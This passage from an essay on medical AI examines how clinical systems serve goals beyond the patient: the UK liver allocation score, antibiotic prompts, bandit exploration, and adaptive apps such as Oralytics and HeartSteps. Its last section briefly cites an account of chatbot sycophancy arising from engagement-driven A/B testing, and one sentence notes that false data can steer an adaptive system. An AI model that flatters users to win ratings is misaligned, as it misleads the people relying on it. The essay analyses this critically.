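But a developer who selects systems by their average score has little reason to correct the minority's treatment. Correcting it adds 0.02 to the average, while raising the majority's benefit from 0.80 to 0.83 adds 0.027. A team with time for only one improvement would choose the second, and the hundred patients would stay on the wrong drug.

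That leaves the correction to the doctor, and future doctors disagree about whether it is their job. Funer, Tinnemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians’ roles and necessary levels of understanding*, interviewed 15 German medical students about two imagined AI systems, one for surgery and one for kidney disease. The students all wanted proof of benefit first, but some thought that once a system had good evidence and official approval, clinicians should choose whatever causes the least harm statistically. Others thought clinicians must understand the system well enough to check its output for the individual patient.

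In the drug example, the students who would rely on the system get 0.76. Those who would check it can reach 0.78, but only if they are good at spotting exceptions. A doctor who finds all 100 minority patients but mistakenly moves 200 majority patients to B also gets 0.76. If she makes more mistakes than that, her patients would do better if she followed the system.

### A score for donated livers

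Drugs A and B are both in plentiful supply, but a donated liver usually goes to one adult, and everyone else who could have used it has to wait. A system that maximises the total benefit from donated livers must therefore sometimes act against the interests of the patient in front of the doctor.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the United Kingdom, has run such a system since March 2018. Its own description of the system, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, lists the expected gains as more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The previous system was regional and ranked patients by how ill they were. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that a simulation run before the change compared ranking by need, by outcome after transplant and by net benefit. Ranking by net benefit reduced deaths on the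 list and produced the most years of life across the population.

The scheme ranks most adults by a Transplant Benefit Score. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* counts 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor in its calculation. When a liver becomes available, the program predicts how long each patient would live with it and how long without any transplant, and subtracts. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. The program counts survival only up to five years, so the score for patient $i$ is roughly

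$$B_i = E\big[\min(T_i^{\text{with}},\,5)\big] - E\big[\min(T_i^{\text{without}},\,5)\big],$$

where $T_i$ is the number of years the patient survives. The calculation uses ordinary regression models, and some people would not call it AI. The choice of what to maximise matters just as much.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from the date of listing rose, and survival after transplant did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and ranged from 6% to 12% in the years after it began. The pandemic disrupted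 some of those years. Offers also switched from regional to national when the new score was introduced, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Why younger patients waited

The five-year limit can change which patient gets the liver. In an invented example, a 35-year-old would live 2.4 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without and 12 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 27.6 years and the older one 11.3. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 2.6 years and the older one 4.3, so the liver goes to the older patient.

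Real predictions show the same pattern. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the score lacked transparency. The same group later modelled it for 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit, adding some synthetic data. The median score was 1,317 days for patients over 60 and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although both groups were equally ill by the standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was similar, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Almost all of the gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for older patients and 861 for younger ones. The researchers cautioned that biases in the waiting list data could make the predictions of survival without a transplant inaccurate.

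Waiting times moved in the same direction. According to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than those over 60 before 2018, and the gap then grew to 156 days. In the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, NHS Blood and Transplant responded that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Both claims are fair, but neither explains why the score should ignore everything after the fifth year.

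In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the five-year limit to convenience, because the developers had only five years of follow-up data readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the limit would understate what younger people gain. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is close to 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. In practice, the score mostly measures how soon someone will die without a transplant, although its designers had promoted it as also counting the benefit after one.

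One complaint about the score is that a younger patient loses a liver to someone else, but any ranking will do that to somebody. A separate complaint is that the score doesn't maximise years of life, which was its stated purpose. This resembles the complaint about the American algorithm that predicted spending instead of medical need. The score also had a fault that affected cancer patients. Its model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive *longer* on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so for about three years cancer patients rarely received a liver under the score. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the score in October 2022.

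Ranking patients partly by urgency would be reasonable even if years of life were all that mattered. The 35-year-old has more than two years in which another liver might arrive, while the 65-year-old has eight months. If the older patient goes first and the younger one gets the next suitable liver, both may live. This defence holds only if younger patients reach the top of the list in time. In the Edinburgh model, many younger patients were likely to get an offer only if they were in the most urgent category of illness, while some older patients were likely to get one even when they were not ill enough to qualify for the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

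The same newspaper followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who found out by accident that the score existed. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked, no doctor could override it, and she had nowhere to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found a web calculator built by a surgeon's research team, entered her own details and saw how her age affected the result.

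Doctors kept some discretion. The score applies to livers donated after brain death, but transplant centres still choose who receives livers donated after the heart has stopped. Those livers made up 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first 90 months, according to NHS Blood and Transplant.

In April 2025, seven patient organisations responded to an official review of the scheme. Their submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), asked for the calculation to be independently reviewed, the age weighting to be reconsidered, and quality of life to be taken into account, since some patients wait for years in a state they describe as existing rather than living. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often develops in people's twenties or thirties.) According to a second statement, PSC Support's *NLOS*, the review's draft recommendations met much of what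 the organisations had asked for. They proposed a simpler score based on need, no unadjusted use of age, a public tool for patients to calculate their own score, and an appeals process.

Progress since then is hard to establish. In late 2025, a paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's Liver Advisory Group described staff as still helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required. In July 2026, the body's public page still presented the 2018 score as the new system. PSC Support had already complained that earlier changes, agreed more than five years before, had never been added to the software.

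### Antibiotics and other people's infections

Treating one patient can also create a risk for others. Broad-spectrum antibiotics kill many kinds of bacteria, including some that resist more common drugs, but each use favours bacteria that resist them. Patients who later catch those bacteria have fewer treatments left. Hospitals call their efforts to limit this use antibiotic stewardship.

Optimising for the population often does the patient no harm. Antibiotics don't treat colds and can cause diarrhoea, so software that discourages doctors from prescribing them for a cold also benefits the patient. The interests of patient and population diverge when someone has a serious infection and the laboratory needs days to identify the bacterium. A broad-spectrum antibiotic will probably work whichever bacterium is responsible, and a narrower one will probably work too but is somewhat more likely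 to fail.

*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of software for this decision at 59 American hospitals. If a doctor ordered a broad-spectrum antibiotic for a pneumonia patient outside intensive care, and the software estimated the risk of a resistant infection at below 10%, a prompt recommended a narrower drug. Hospitals with the prompts also gave doctors education and feedback. They used 28.4% less broad-spectrum treatment in the first three days than hospitals with ordinary stewardship. Length of stay and time to transfer into intensive care did not differ significantly.

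Whether such a prompt has a non-therapeutic objective depends on where the 10% comes from. Let $p$ be the risk that the infection resists the narrow drug, $L$ the patient's loss if the first treatment fails, $h$ the harm that the broad drug does to her, and $E$ the harm that its use does to other people. A doctor who considers only the patient should choose the broad drug when $p > h/L$. A steward who counts everyone should choose it when

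$$p > \frac{h+E}{L}.$$

With invented values of $L = 0.20$, $h = 0.01$ and $E = 0.01$, the thresholds are 5% and 10%. On either calculation, a patient with a 2% risk should get the narrow drug and one with a 15% risk should get the broad drug. Only patients whose risk falls between the thresholds are worse off under the higher one. For a patient with an 8% risk, the narrow drug adds an expected harm of $0.08\times0.20 = 0.016$ and avoids a harm of 0.01, a net loss of 0.006, equivalent to a 0.6% risk of death.

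But if the broad drug harms the patient herself twice as much, so that $h = 0.02$, the patient-only threshold is also 10%, and the same prompt is therapeutic. The trial's results suggest that any loss to patients was small, but length of stay is too coarse a measure to rule out a loss of 0.006.

### The case for counting other patients

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that many people may match the same liver. When several people need it, someone has to go without. If there were no common rule and every doctor fought only for their own patient, livers would tend to go to patients with forceful doctors. Ranking the sickest first also has drawbacks. *Benefit in liver transplantation* notes that the most urgent patients are often so ill by the time they get an organ that their chances afterwards are worse.

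Antibiotic stewardship is another reason to set treatment thresholds for a population. A broad-spectrum antibiotic benefits the patient who takes it, but the resistance it promotes mostly harms other people. If every doctor uses a threshold that considers only the patient being treated, all of their patients may end up worse off than under a stricter one, including those who receive the drug this year and need it again in ten years.

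A more ambitious argument is that population objectives serve the patient's own interest, judged before she knows whether she will fall ill. Suppose she is equally likely to become the 35-year-old or the 65-year-old in the invented liver case, with one liver between them. A rule that gives the liver to whoever gains the most years over a lifetime would gain her 13.8 years on average, compared with 5.7 under the rule with the five-year limit. She would choose the first rule in advance, even though she might turn out to be the 65-year-old who loses by it. This is a reason to support a population objective, but also a reason to reject the version the scheme adopted.

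The argument has limits. A cautious person might prefer a rule that protects whoever is closest to death, even if that lowers the average. Trivedi pointed out that many younger patients were born with liver disease or developed it in childhood, so nobody could have asked them to choose a rule before they knew they would be ill. The argument suits antibiotics better, because almost anyone may catch a resistant infection and few people know in advance that they will.

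### Rationing at the bedside

The main argument against letting these objectives into a doctor's advice is that doctors are supposed to act for their own patients. Doctors ration at the bedside when they withhold something useful from their own patient for the sake of others. Patients tell their doctors private things and follow their advice because they believe it is meant for them. Doctors are also badly placed to allocate care because they see only their own patients, can't tell who will benefit from what they withhold, and may be stricter than their colleagues. Lysaght, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare*, state the usual standard that clinical care weighs possible harms against the expected benefit to the individual patient, whereas research may justify risks by the benefit to the public.

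Defenders reply that doctors ration constantly. For example, a doctor who spends forty minutes with one patient makes the next one wait. That is true, but the doctor knows she is rationing her time, and the people in the waiting room can see it. Defenders also argue that nobody but the prescriber allocates antibiotics, since no national office ranks pneumonia patients. This argument is better, but it shows only that somebody must set a policy for prescribers to apply, not that each prescriber should invent one.

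The British liver scheme separates the two roles. A surgeon can press for a patient while a national body applies the ranking, and the patient knows that the surgeon is on their side. Decision support can combine the roles again. If a program adds $E$ to its threshold and displays only "narrow-spectrum drug recommended", the doctor rations without having decided to. If the patient at 8% risk turns out to have a resistant infection, the doctor will have to defend the choice as care for that patient, even though the recommendation was based partly on the benefit to others.

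Secrecy also makes it harder for patients to seek alternatives. A patient who knows that a rule has put her low on a list can ask about other centres or a relative who might donate part of a liver, but Meredith didn't know the score existed and could do little about it. Officials may worry that disclosure will cause distress or that the calculation is too complicated. The web calculator seems to answer the second worry, since Meredith only needed to see how the score applied to her own case.

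The lack of an appeal is harder to judge. Each patient who wins an appeal moves someone else down the list, and articulate patients with persistent doctors will probably win more often. But without a route for exceptions, a formula that is wrong for a whole group, as in the cancer error, stays wrong for each member until someone re-estimates it. PSC Support favours individual appeals alongside standard extra points for certain diagnoses. The standard points would limit the advantage of a persuasive letter. PSC Support also argues that an appeal is of little use unless patients can see their score.

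Narayanan and colleagues object more generally that programs that rank people by predicted outcomes favour the greatest total benefit because it is easy to calculate, while questions about who deserves help are hard to answer by calculation. They don't reject the ethic of maximising total benefit, but they want the public to choose it deliberately.

Whether the score includes quality of life can matter considerably. PSC Support wants it included, while Narayanan and colleagues warn that weighting years by quality gives disabled people lower priority, and both can be right. Suppose two patients would each live 2.4 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, a gain of 1.9 years. The first has a disease that reduces her quality of life to 0.4, and a transplant would restore it to 0.9. The second has a disability unrelated to the liver, and someone has rated that patient's quality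 of life at 0.6 both before and after a transplant.

$$4.3\times0.9-2.4\times0.4 = 2.91 \qquad\qquad 4.3\times0.6-2.4\times0.6 = 1.14$$

The same adjustment helps a patient whose suffering a transplant would cure but penalises one whose disability it would leave unchanged. A health service could avoid this penalty by counting only the suffering that the liver disease causes, but it would have to build that rule into the calculation deliberately.

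### What would make a population objective legitimate

A non-therapeutic objective that takes other patients' needs into account can still be legitimate, even for a patient who would do better without it, just as a queue is legitimate even for someone who would rather be at the front.

One condition is that someone who answers to the public decides how much one patient may lose for others. NHS Blood and Transplant meets this condition reasonably well. Its published liver policy comes from the Liver Advisory Group and needs approval from a separate governance group. Patient organisations could respond to the review, although their warning in 2015 had no effect. A software vendor that raises its antibiotic threshold from 5% to 10% because its founders care about resistance may do some good, but nobody authorised it to make that trade-off. A claim to act for the population is not enough, because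 an insurer could also describe its savings as a benefit to everyone who pays premiums.

The rules also have to be public, in enough detail for outsiders to find mistakes. NHS Blood and Transplant says its allocation policies should be clear, evidence-based as far as possible, and founded on equity, fairness, benefit and utility. Those four principles can favour different patients, so the weight given to each matters more than the list. A hospital using the antibiotic prompt would have to publish $E$ as well as the 10%. Attia's group and the patient organisations could criticise the liver score because they had learned enough about how it worked, but the cancer error still lasted for years.

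Doctor and patient must also be able to see the trade-off when it affects them, and the liver scheme did worst on this condition. A prompt could show the best option for this patient, the option the policy recommends, and how to request an exception. A doctor could then tell a patient with pneumonia that the broader drug would be very slightly safer for her, that the hospital limits its use to protect other people, and that she can ask for a review. If the software shows only the final recommendation, the doctor won't know any of this and can't tell her.

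## Systems that learn from the patients they advise

The liver scheme and the antibiotic prompt can disadvantage one patient to benefit another, who needs the liver or might otherwise catch a resistant infection. An online learning system can also disadvantage a patient to gain information. If it always recommends the treatment with the best record so far, it learns nothing more about the alternatives, one of which may be better. To find out, it has to recommend a treatment that currently looks worse to some patients, which computer scientists call exploration.

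### Two treatments and 10,000 patients

The standard model of the problem is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler chooses between two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates, so each pull is both a chance to win and a test of that lever. In the medical version, the levers are treatments, and treating a patient is one pull.

Suppose treatment A works for 70% of patients and treatment B for 60%, but nobody knows this yet. The simplest algorithm for the problem is called epsilon-greedy:

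1. For each treatment, count the patients who have received it and those who have recovered.
2. When a new patient arrives, pick a treatment at random with probability $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), here 10%. Otherwise pick the one with the higher recovery rate so far.
3. Record whether the patient recovers, and update the counts.

Once the counts favour A, the only patients who get B are half of those treated at random. Over 10,000 patients that comes to

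$$10{,}000\times0.10\times\tfrac{1}{2}=500 \text{ patients on B}, \qquad 500\times(0.70-0.60)=50 \text{ fewer recoveries}$$

than if everyone had received A. The real cost is slightly higher, because the early counts may favour B for a while.

Not exploring can lead to far fewer recoveries. A system might try each treatment once and from then on use whichever has the better record. There is an 18% chance (0.30 × 0.60) that the patient on A stays ill and the patient on B recovers. A's recorded recovery rate is then zero and B's can never fall that low, so every later patient gets B and about 1,000 fewer recover than would have on A. This risk alone means about 180 fewer recoveries on average, compared with 50 fewer from exploring.

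Of the 500 patients on B, 300 recover when 350 would have recovered on A, and nobody can tell which 50 lost out. Whether gains to later patients offset this loss depends on what doctors would have done without the system. If they would have used B, each later patient who gets A instead has a 0.10 higher chance of recovery, and 500 such patients offset the loss. If they would have used A, the exploration only confirms their choice, and nothing offsets the loss. Any benefit goes to other people, because patients who got B for an illness that occurs only once cannot use the better advice that follows.

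With a fixed $\varepsilon$, there are also 50 fewer recoveries among the next 10,000 patients, although by then it is clear which treatment is better. An ordinary trial would stop after about 364 patients on each treatment, by the formula for trial size used earlier for defaults. It would result in about 36 fewer recoveries, and everyone afterwards could receive the better treatment. Continued exploration is useful because treatments change. If surgeons became better at B and its success rate rose to 80%, a system that had stopped using B would never detect the improvement.

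Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores less as evidence builds up. (Dennis Thompson, who wrote about conflicts of interest, is a different person.)

1. For each treatment, keep a probability distribution over its possible recovery rates. With no evidence at the start, this is a $\text{Beta}(s+1, f+1)$ distribution after $s$ recoveries and $f$ failures, and it narrows as patients accumulate.
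2. When a new patient arrives, draw one rate at random from each distribution.
3. Give the patient the treatment with the higher draw.
4. Record the outcome and update that treatment's distribution.

The chance that a patient gets each treatment then equals the current probability that the treatment is better. If 14 of 20 patients have recovered on A and 12 of 20 on B, the next patient has about a 26% chance of getting B. If 140 of 200 have recovered on A and 120 of 200 on B, the chance is about 2%.

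### What the patient gives up

The counterfactual test compares how the system would treat the same patient if her result were more or less useful to it. Suppose 14 of 20 patients have recovered on A and 12 of 20 on B. If she is the last person who will ever have this disease, nobody could use what her treatment reveals, so a sensible designer would switch off the random draws and give her A. If thousands of patients are still to come, she has a 26% chance of getting B. Her treatment depends on other people's need for information, which makes the objective non-therapeutic.

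Under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ at 10%, a patient's expected loss before the draw is only half a percentage point in her chance of recovery, but it rises to ten points if she draws B.

Defenders of randomised trials usually answer by appealing to equipoise, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. If nobody has reason to prefer treatment A to treatment B, a patient randomly assigned to B can't expect to do worse than if her doctor had chosen for her. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that the relevant uncertainty is disagreement among experts, so a trial may continue even if an individual doctor prefers one treatment.

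This works for the first patients but weakens with each later one. By the 9,000th patient under epsilon-greedy, nobody who had seen the counts would doubt which treatment was better. Thompson sampling does better, but at 14 out of 20 for A and 12 out of 20 for B, the evidence already leans towards A, and a doctor who cared only about this patient would choose A every time. Freedman's version would still allow the draw, because 40 patients rarely settle a disagreement among experts. But it assumes that the experts can see the evidence. An adaptive system's evidence may be held in a company's database, and doctors may remain divided only because the company hasn't published it.

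Another reply is that the patient herself benefits from what the system learned from earlier patients. Suppose that without the system, medicine would have settled on A or B by luck. Her chance of recovery would then average 65%, compared with about 69.5% under a system that explores on everyone, including her. But it would be 70% if the system learned from everyone else and exempted her. So the argument shows that she should in fairness share a burden that earlier patients bore for her, not that the exploration is for her own good. It also doesn't apply to the earliest patients, because the system had nobody to learn from before them.

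The comparison with ordinary practice seems a stronger reply. Doctors already vary in what they prescribe, often because of where they trained. If they split evenly between A and B out of habit, 5,000 of the 10,000 patients get B, 500 fewer recover, and nobody learns anything. Exploration cuts that loss to 50, and it's hard to see why patients should prefer the habit. But this argument supports exploring while practice is divided, not continuing once the answer is known. Also, a doctor who prescribes B from habit can honestly tell her patient that she believes it is right for them, while a doctor who unknowingly passes on an exploratory recommendation will give the patient a false reason for it.

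None of these replies is needed if a system treats the same person many times and learns only from her, because exploration can then be therapeutic. For example, someone who takes a daily painkiller may do worse for a week on a second drug but then benefit for years from knowing which one suits her.

### Research or care

Doctors already have rules for research, which puts knowledge ahead of the patient. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, argue that these rules should cover most medical systems that keep learning after release. They start from the Belmont Report, a 1978 American document that distinguished research from clinical practice. Under its definitions, clinical practice aims solely at the wellbeing of an individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research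 tests a hypothesis and contributes to "generalizable knowledge".

They point out that training a model on patients' data before release counts as research, and that the process is essentially the same after release. A patient would usually get the same benefit from a system that didn't train on her data, so the learning must be for somebody else. They make an exception for a device that learns only from its wearer, such as an implant that predicts one person's seizures, as long as nobody uses the results to improve other people's devices.

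Most of this discussion concerns systems that retrain on records of past cases but don't vary their advice to learn from the results. Under the counterfactual test, such a system can be therapeutic, because a patient gets the same advice whether or not anyone later uses her record. A system that does vary its advice to learn also changes her treatment, so the case for calling it research is even stronger.

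Sparrow and colleagues give a reason to watch systems that record patient data, too. A product that improves with use gives its maker an incentive to enlist patients who don't need it, especially those with rare conditions, whose data are worth the most. The maker may also want to exclude patients who would benefit but whose data would make the model worse. Patients might have to undergo extra tests solely to label the data, though Sparrow and colleagues concede that this worry is somewhat speculative.

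The main alternative is the learning health system, the Institute of Medicine's idea that hospitals should routinely generate knowledge from the care they provide. Ruth Faden and colleagues argued in 2013 that the level of oversight in such a system should depend on an activity's risks and benefits, regardless of whether it is labelled research or treatment. That seems right for toothbrush reminders and chemotherapy, which need different levels of oversight. Sparrow and colleagues answer that the relationship matters as well as the risk, because a designer who wants a better model has different obligations to the patient than her doctor does.

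Classifying these systems as research would require ethics board review and, normally, written consent. Many adaptive systems will probably be diagnostic tools, which clinics often use without formal consent, so the added work could make some of them impractical. A board could waive consent, accept a spoken agreement, or treat agreement to the system's use as covering the learning too. Sparrow and colleagues want boards to decide case by case until there is more experience. A waiver is easier to defend for a system that only keeps records than for one that sometimes chooses a patient's drug at random.

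They also suggest letting only some devices learn, treating those as research, and then releasing the results to the other devices. In the bandit example, 1,000 volunteers would agree to random treatment, and the other 9,000 patients would get whichever treatment looked best. The system would still give B to 500 people on average and lose 50 recoveries, but all of those people would have agreed to the risk. Volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so the results might apply less well to the rest.

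### Different advice in March and in June

Consent to an adaptive system is also harder to define because the system changes. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) distinguishes change over time from differences between copies in use at the same time. If two hospitals install the same program and each copy learns from local patients, the copies become different. The woman with a blood pressure of 148 over 92 might get one recommendation in March and another in June, or different recommendations at two hospitals on the same afternoon, even though nothing about her has changed.

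Some of that drift is useful, since a copy that adapts to its own patients may serve a minority group that the original training data left out. But an adaptive system can also pick up a dangerous pattern after release. Hatherley and Sparrow recall a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because of a real but misleading correlation in the records. Testing can catch that fault in a locked system, but an adaptive one might acquire it after testing. An update can also erase what a model learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Anyone who feeds false data into an adaptive system can affect all its future advice.

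Doctors have to judge how far to trust a tool, and an adaptive tool may change faster than they can revise that judgement. Hatherley and Sparrow expect that some doctors will start choosing which data to enter to steer the system, as people do with music recommendations. Auditors have a similar difficulty, because the result of a counterfactual test applies only to the system as it was at that hospital when the test was done.

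Developers can stop copies of a system from becoming different by training them all on pooled data. But a single model for everyone may work best for the largest group, or may not work well for any group. Sparrow and colleagues think this puts a severe ethical limit on pooled learning, because some patients would bear the burdens of research that is likely to lead to worse treatment for people like them.

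### HeartSteps and the cost of a prompt

Researchers have mostly tried online learning where a bad guess does little harm. The best-documented examples come from Harvard statistician Susan Murphy's group and involve phone prompts to walk or brush one's teeth.

HeartSteps encourages sedentary adults to walk. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes the first version, a wristband and an app that suggested short walks, which researchers tested in a six-week micro-randomised trial. In such a trial, a computer repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a prompt, so researchers can measure the effect of a single prompt.

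An algorithm rewarded only for steps in the next half hour will send too many prompts. Each one may produce a few steps, but people come to ignore them or delete the app. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the statistical problems, gives this as the reason that HeartSteps, a walking app, can't experiment freely with its prompts. The possible rewards the survey mentions include later step counts, how people feel about exercise, and engagement with the app, the last of which doesn't concern the walker's health or feelings.

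*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes the learning algorithm for the second version of HeartSteps. The algorithm adds a "dosage" variable for the burden of recent prompts and uses it to estimate the delayed harm of sending another. It also learns separately for each participant, so a badly timed prompt on Monday can improve the same person's prompts on Thursday. This comes close to the single-patient exception, although the researchers used data from the first version to test the second. They reported good performance in simulations and checked the algorithm on pilot data, but neither is yet evidence that people walked more.

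### Learning when to mention toothbrushing

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of Oralytics in which 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles received a toothbrush with sensors and an app. Twice a day for 70 days, an algorithm based on Thompson sampling set the probability of sending each patient a prompt shortly before their usual brushing time. It based this probability on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the patient had opened the app the day before. Every Sunday it used everyone's data to update a single model.

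The reward for person $i$ at decision $t$ was

$$R_{i,t} = Q_{i,t} - C_{i,t},$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the brushing that followed and $C$ is a cost that approximates how a prompt sent now affects later behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt adds five seconds of good brushing tonight but loses seven over the following week because the person starts to tune prompts out. Judged by $Q$ alone, the prompt is worth sending. With $C$ set at seven, it isn't.

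The penalty looks therapeutic, since it protects the same person's teeth later on. But a penalty for annoying participants would also serve the researchers' interest in keeping them in the trial. To separate the two motives, one would ask whether the team would have set $C$ at the same level if dropouts had not harmed the trial.

To check what the algorithm had learned, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial many times with no true effect of prompts in a given situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm had learned that prompts help in the evening for people who brush poorly, have had few prompts and haven't opened the app. It had also learned that prompts don't help in the morning for people who already brush almost ideally and have had several. A third apparent finding, about mornings and poor brushers, was probably chance, though the team might have accepted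 it as real without the simulation.

They also tested the choice to pool everyone's data. In simulations based on the 72 participants with usable records, the average brushing score was 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 with a separate model for each person. The 25th-percentile score was 43.0 either way. So pooling didn't noticeably hurt the worst brushers, which slightly eases Sparrow's worry. But pooling would be expected to fail people who respond differently to prompts, and they are not necessarily the poor brushers.

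*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a similar trial for young adults who use cannabis. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and participants' phones fell back on a stored schedule. In MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm's records were not corrected, and one person received the prompt decision meant for another, a fault that engineers fixed within a day. When the software couldn't choose, both systems sent prompts with a probability of one half. Choosing at random is harmless for a toothbrushing reminder but would not be for a dose of insulin. A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), left out ten Oralytics participants because synchronisation problems had delivered messages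 outside their 70 days.

Both teams also checked that the probability of sending a prompt stayed within set limits. Such limits can keep some decisions random even after the algorithm has a clear answer. This randomness makes the data easier to analyse but doesn't help the person using the toothbrush, so it serves a small non-therapeutic objective, in a study that participants had agreed to join.

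It is not yet clear whether Oralytics improves dental health. Trella and colleagues left the main health analysis of the first trial to a separate publication. A second trial is due to enroll 230 participants and finish in September 2027, according to the registry entry copied in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*. For 19 weeks, half the participants will get the learning system and half will get ordinary instruction and feedback, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*.

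### A larger test with Fitbit users

The largest trial of this kind so far comes from Google, which owns Fitbit. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) assigned 13,463 users to no prompts, random prompts, prompts chosen by fixed rules from a survey, or prompts chosen by a learning algorithm. The analysis covered the 7,711 users with enough data.

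| Comparison with the learning algorithm | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 296 | 210 |
| Random prompts | 218 | 147 |
| Fixed rules | 238 | 135 |

All the differences in the first month were statistically significant. In the second month, only the difference from no prompts was significant, and that was not one of the four primary comparisons the researchers had chosen in advance. None of those four was significant, so the paper's phrase "compelling evidence" is too strong. Prompts chosen by the algorithm probably make people walk slightly more than no prompts, but it's uncertain whether, after two months of learning, the algorithm's prompts work better than prompts picked at random.

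The reward was the relative change in a person's steps over the 24 hours after a prompt, with no penalty for burdening people or losing them later. Lee and colleagues suspect that this reward design is partly why the effect faded. That fits the reasoning behind HeartSteps, but the trial didn't compare different rewards.

It is unclear how much the system explored. It used epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon$ at 0.7 or 0.8, which by the paper's definition means that 70% to 80% of prompts were random. But the paper also says that a lower $\varepsilon$ means more exploration, which would make the share 20% to 30%. For walking prompts, this ambiguity is a nuisance to other researchers. With the two treatments in the bandit example, however, patients and ethics boards would need to know the exploration rate, because a rate of 75% would lead to 375 fewer recoveries among 10,000 patients, and a rate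 of 25% would lead to 125 fewer.

### Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators built their procedures around products that stay the same, such as drugs. If a regulator approves a system that keeps learning, patients may be advised by a version the regulator never examined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a solution in 2019 and followed it with an action plan in 2021. A manufacturer would submit a protocol with its application that describes how the system may change and how the company will control the risks. Hatherley and Sparrow object that the FDA gave little indication in its proposal of who would monitor the changes, and even suggested that manufacturers might do it themselves.

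Congress put the idea into law in December 2022. A company can now get a plan for specified future changes approved with the device, then make those changes without a new application. Such plans suit periodic retraining, where staff test each version before release. They are less suited to a system that changes after every patient, because no one has time to test each version.

True online learning remains rare in regulated clinical products, which still had to be locked to get premarket approval when Hatherley wrote in 2024. Trella and colleagues list earlier trials on exercise, weight loss, taking medicines, pain, cannabis and smoking, most of which tried to change people's habits. Periodic retraining avoids the random draws, but the company still has an interest in having more patients to learn from.

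By approving a plan for changes, a regulator can establish that every version of a system stays accurate enough to sell. But within the approved limits, a patient could still get the treatment that looks worse because the bandit algorithm is collecting data on it.

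## Engagement as an objective

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as return visits, session length, clicks or approval ratings. One of the possible rewards for the HeartSteps walking app was how much people used it. Adherence is how closely a patient follows a treatment, such as the share of her prescribed tablets that she takes. An app can record both, and it is easy to report one as if it were the other.

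Suppose the woman with high blood pressure installs an app that reminds her to take her tablet. After three months she takes it out of habit with her morning coffee, and she deletes the app. She still takes every tablet, but her engagement is now zero. Another patient opens the app every evening and reads about salt, but skips half his tablets. A developer trying to increase monthly users would prefer the second patient, even though the first is the better outcome for blood pressure.

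Adherence is only a proxy for health. A patient may be right to stop taking a drug that makes her dizzy, though its manufacturer would gain if she continued. Adherence also overlaps with engagement when an app delivers the treatment, such as a course of exercises for insomnia, because a patient who never opens the app gets no treatment. But such a course is supposed to end, and a developer that earns money for each active user has a reason to prolong it.

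### How engagement enters a system

Product testing is the least visible way for engagement to become an objective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a release the company gives a candidate version to a small number of users in an A/B test, then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Each test only picks between a few candidates, but a company that runs one at every update will gradually favour whatever brings people back.

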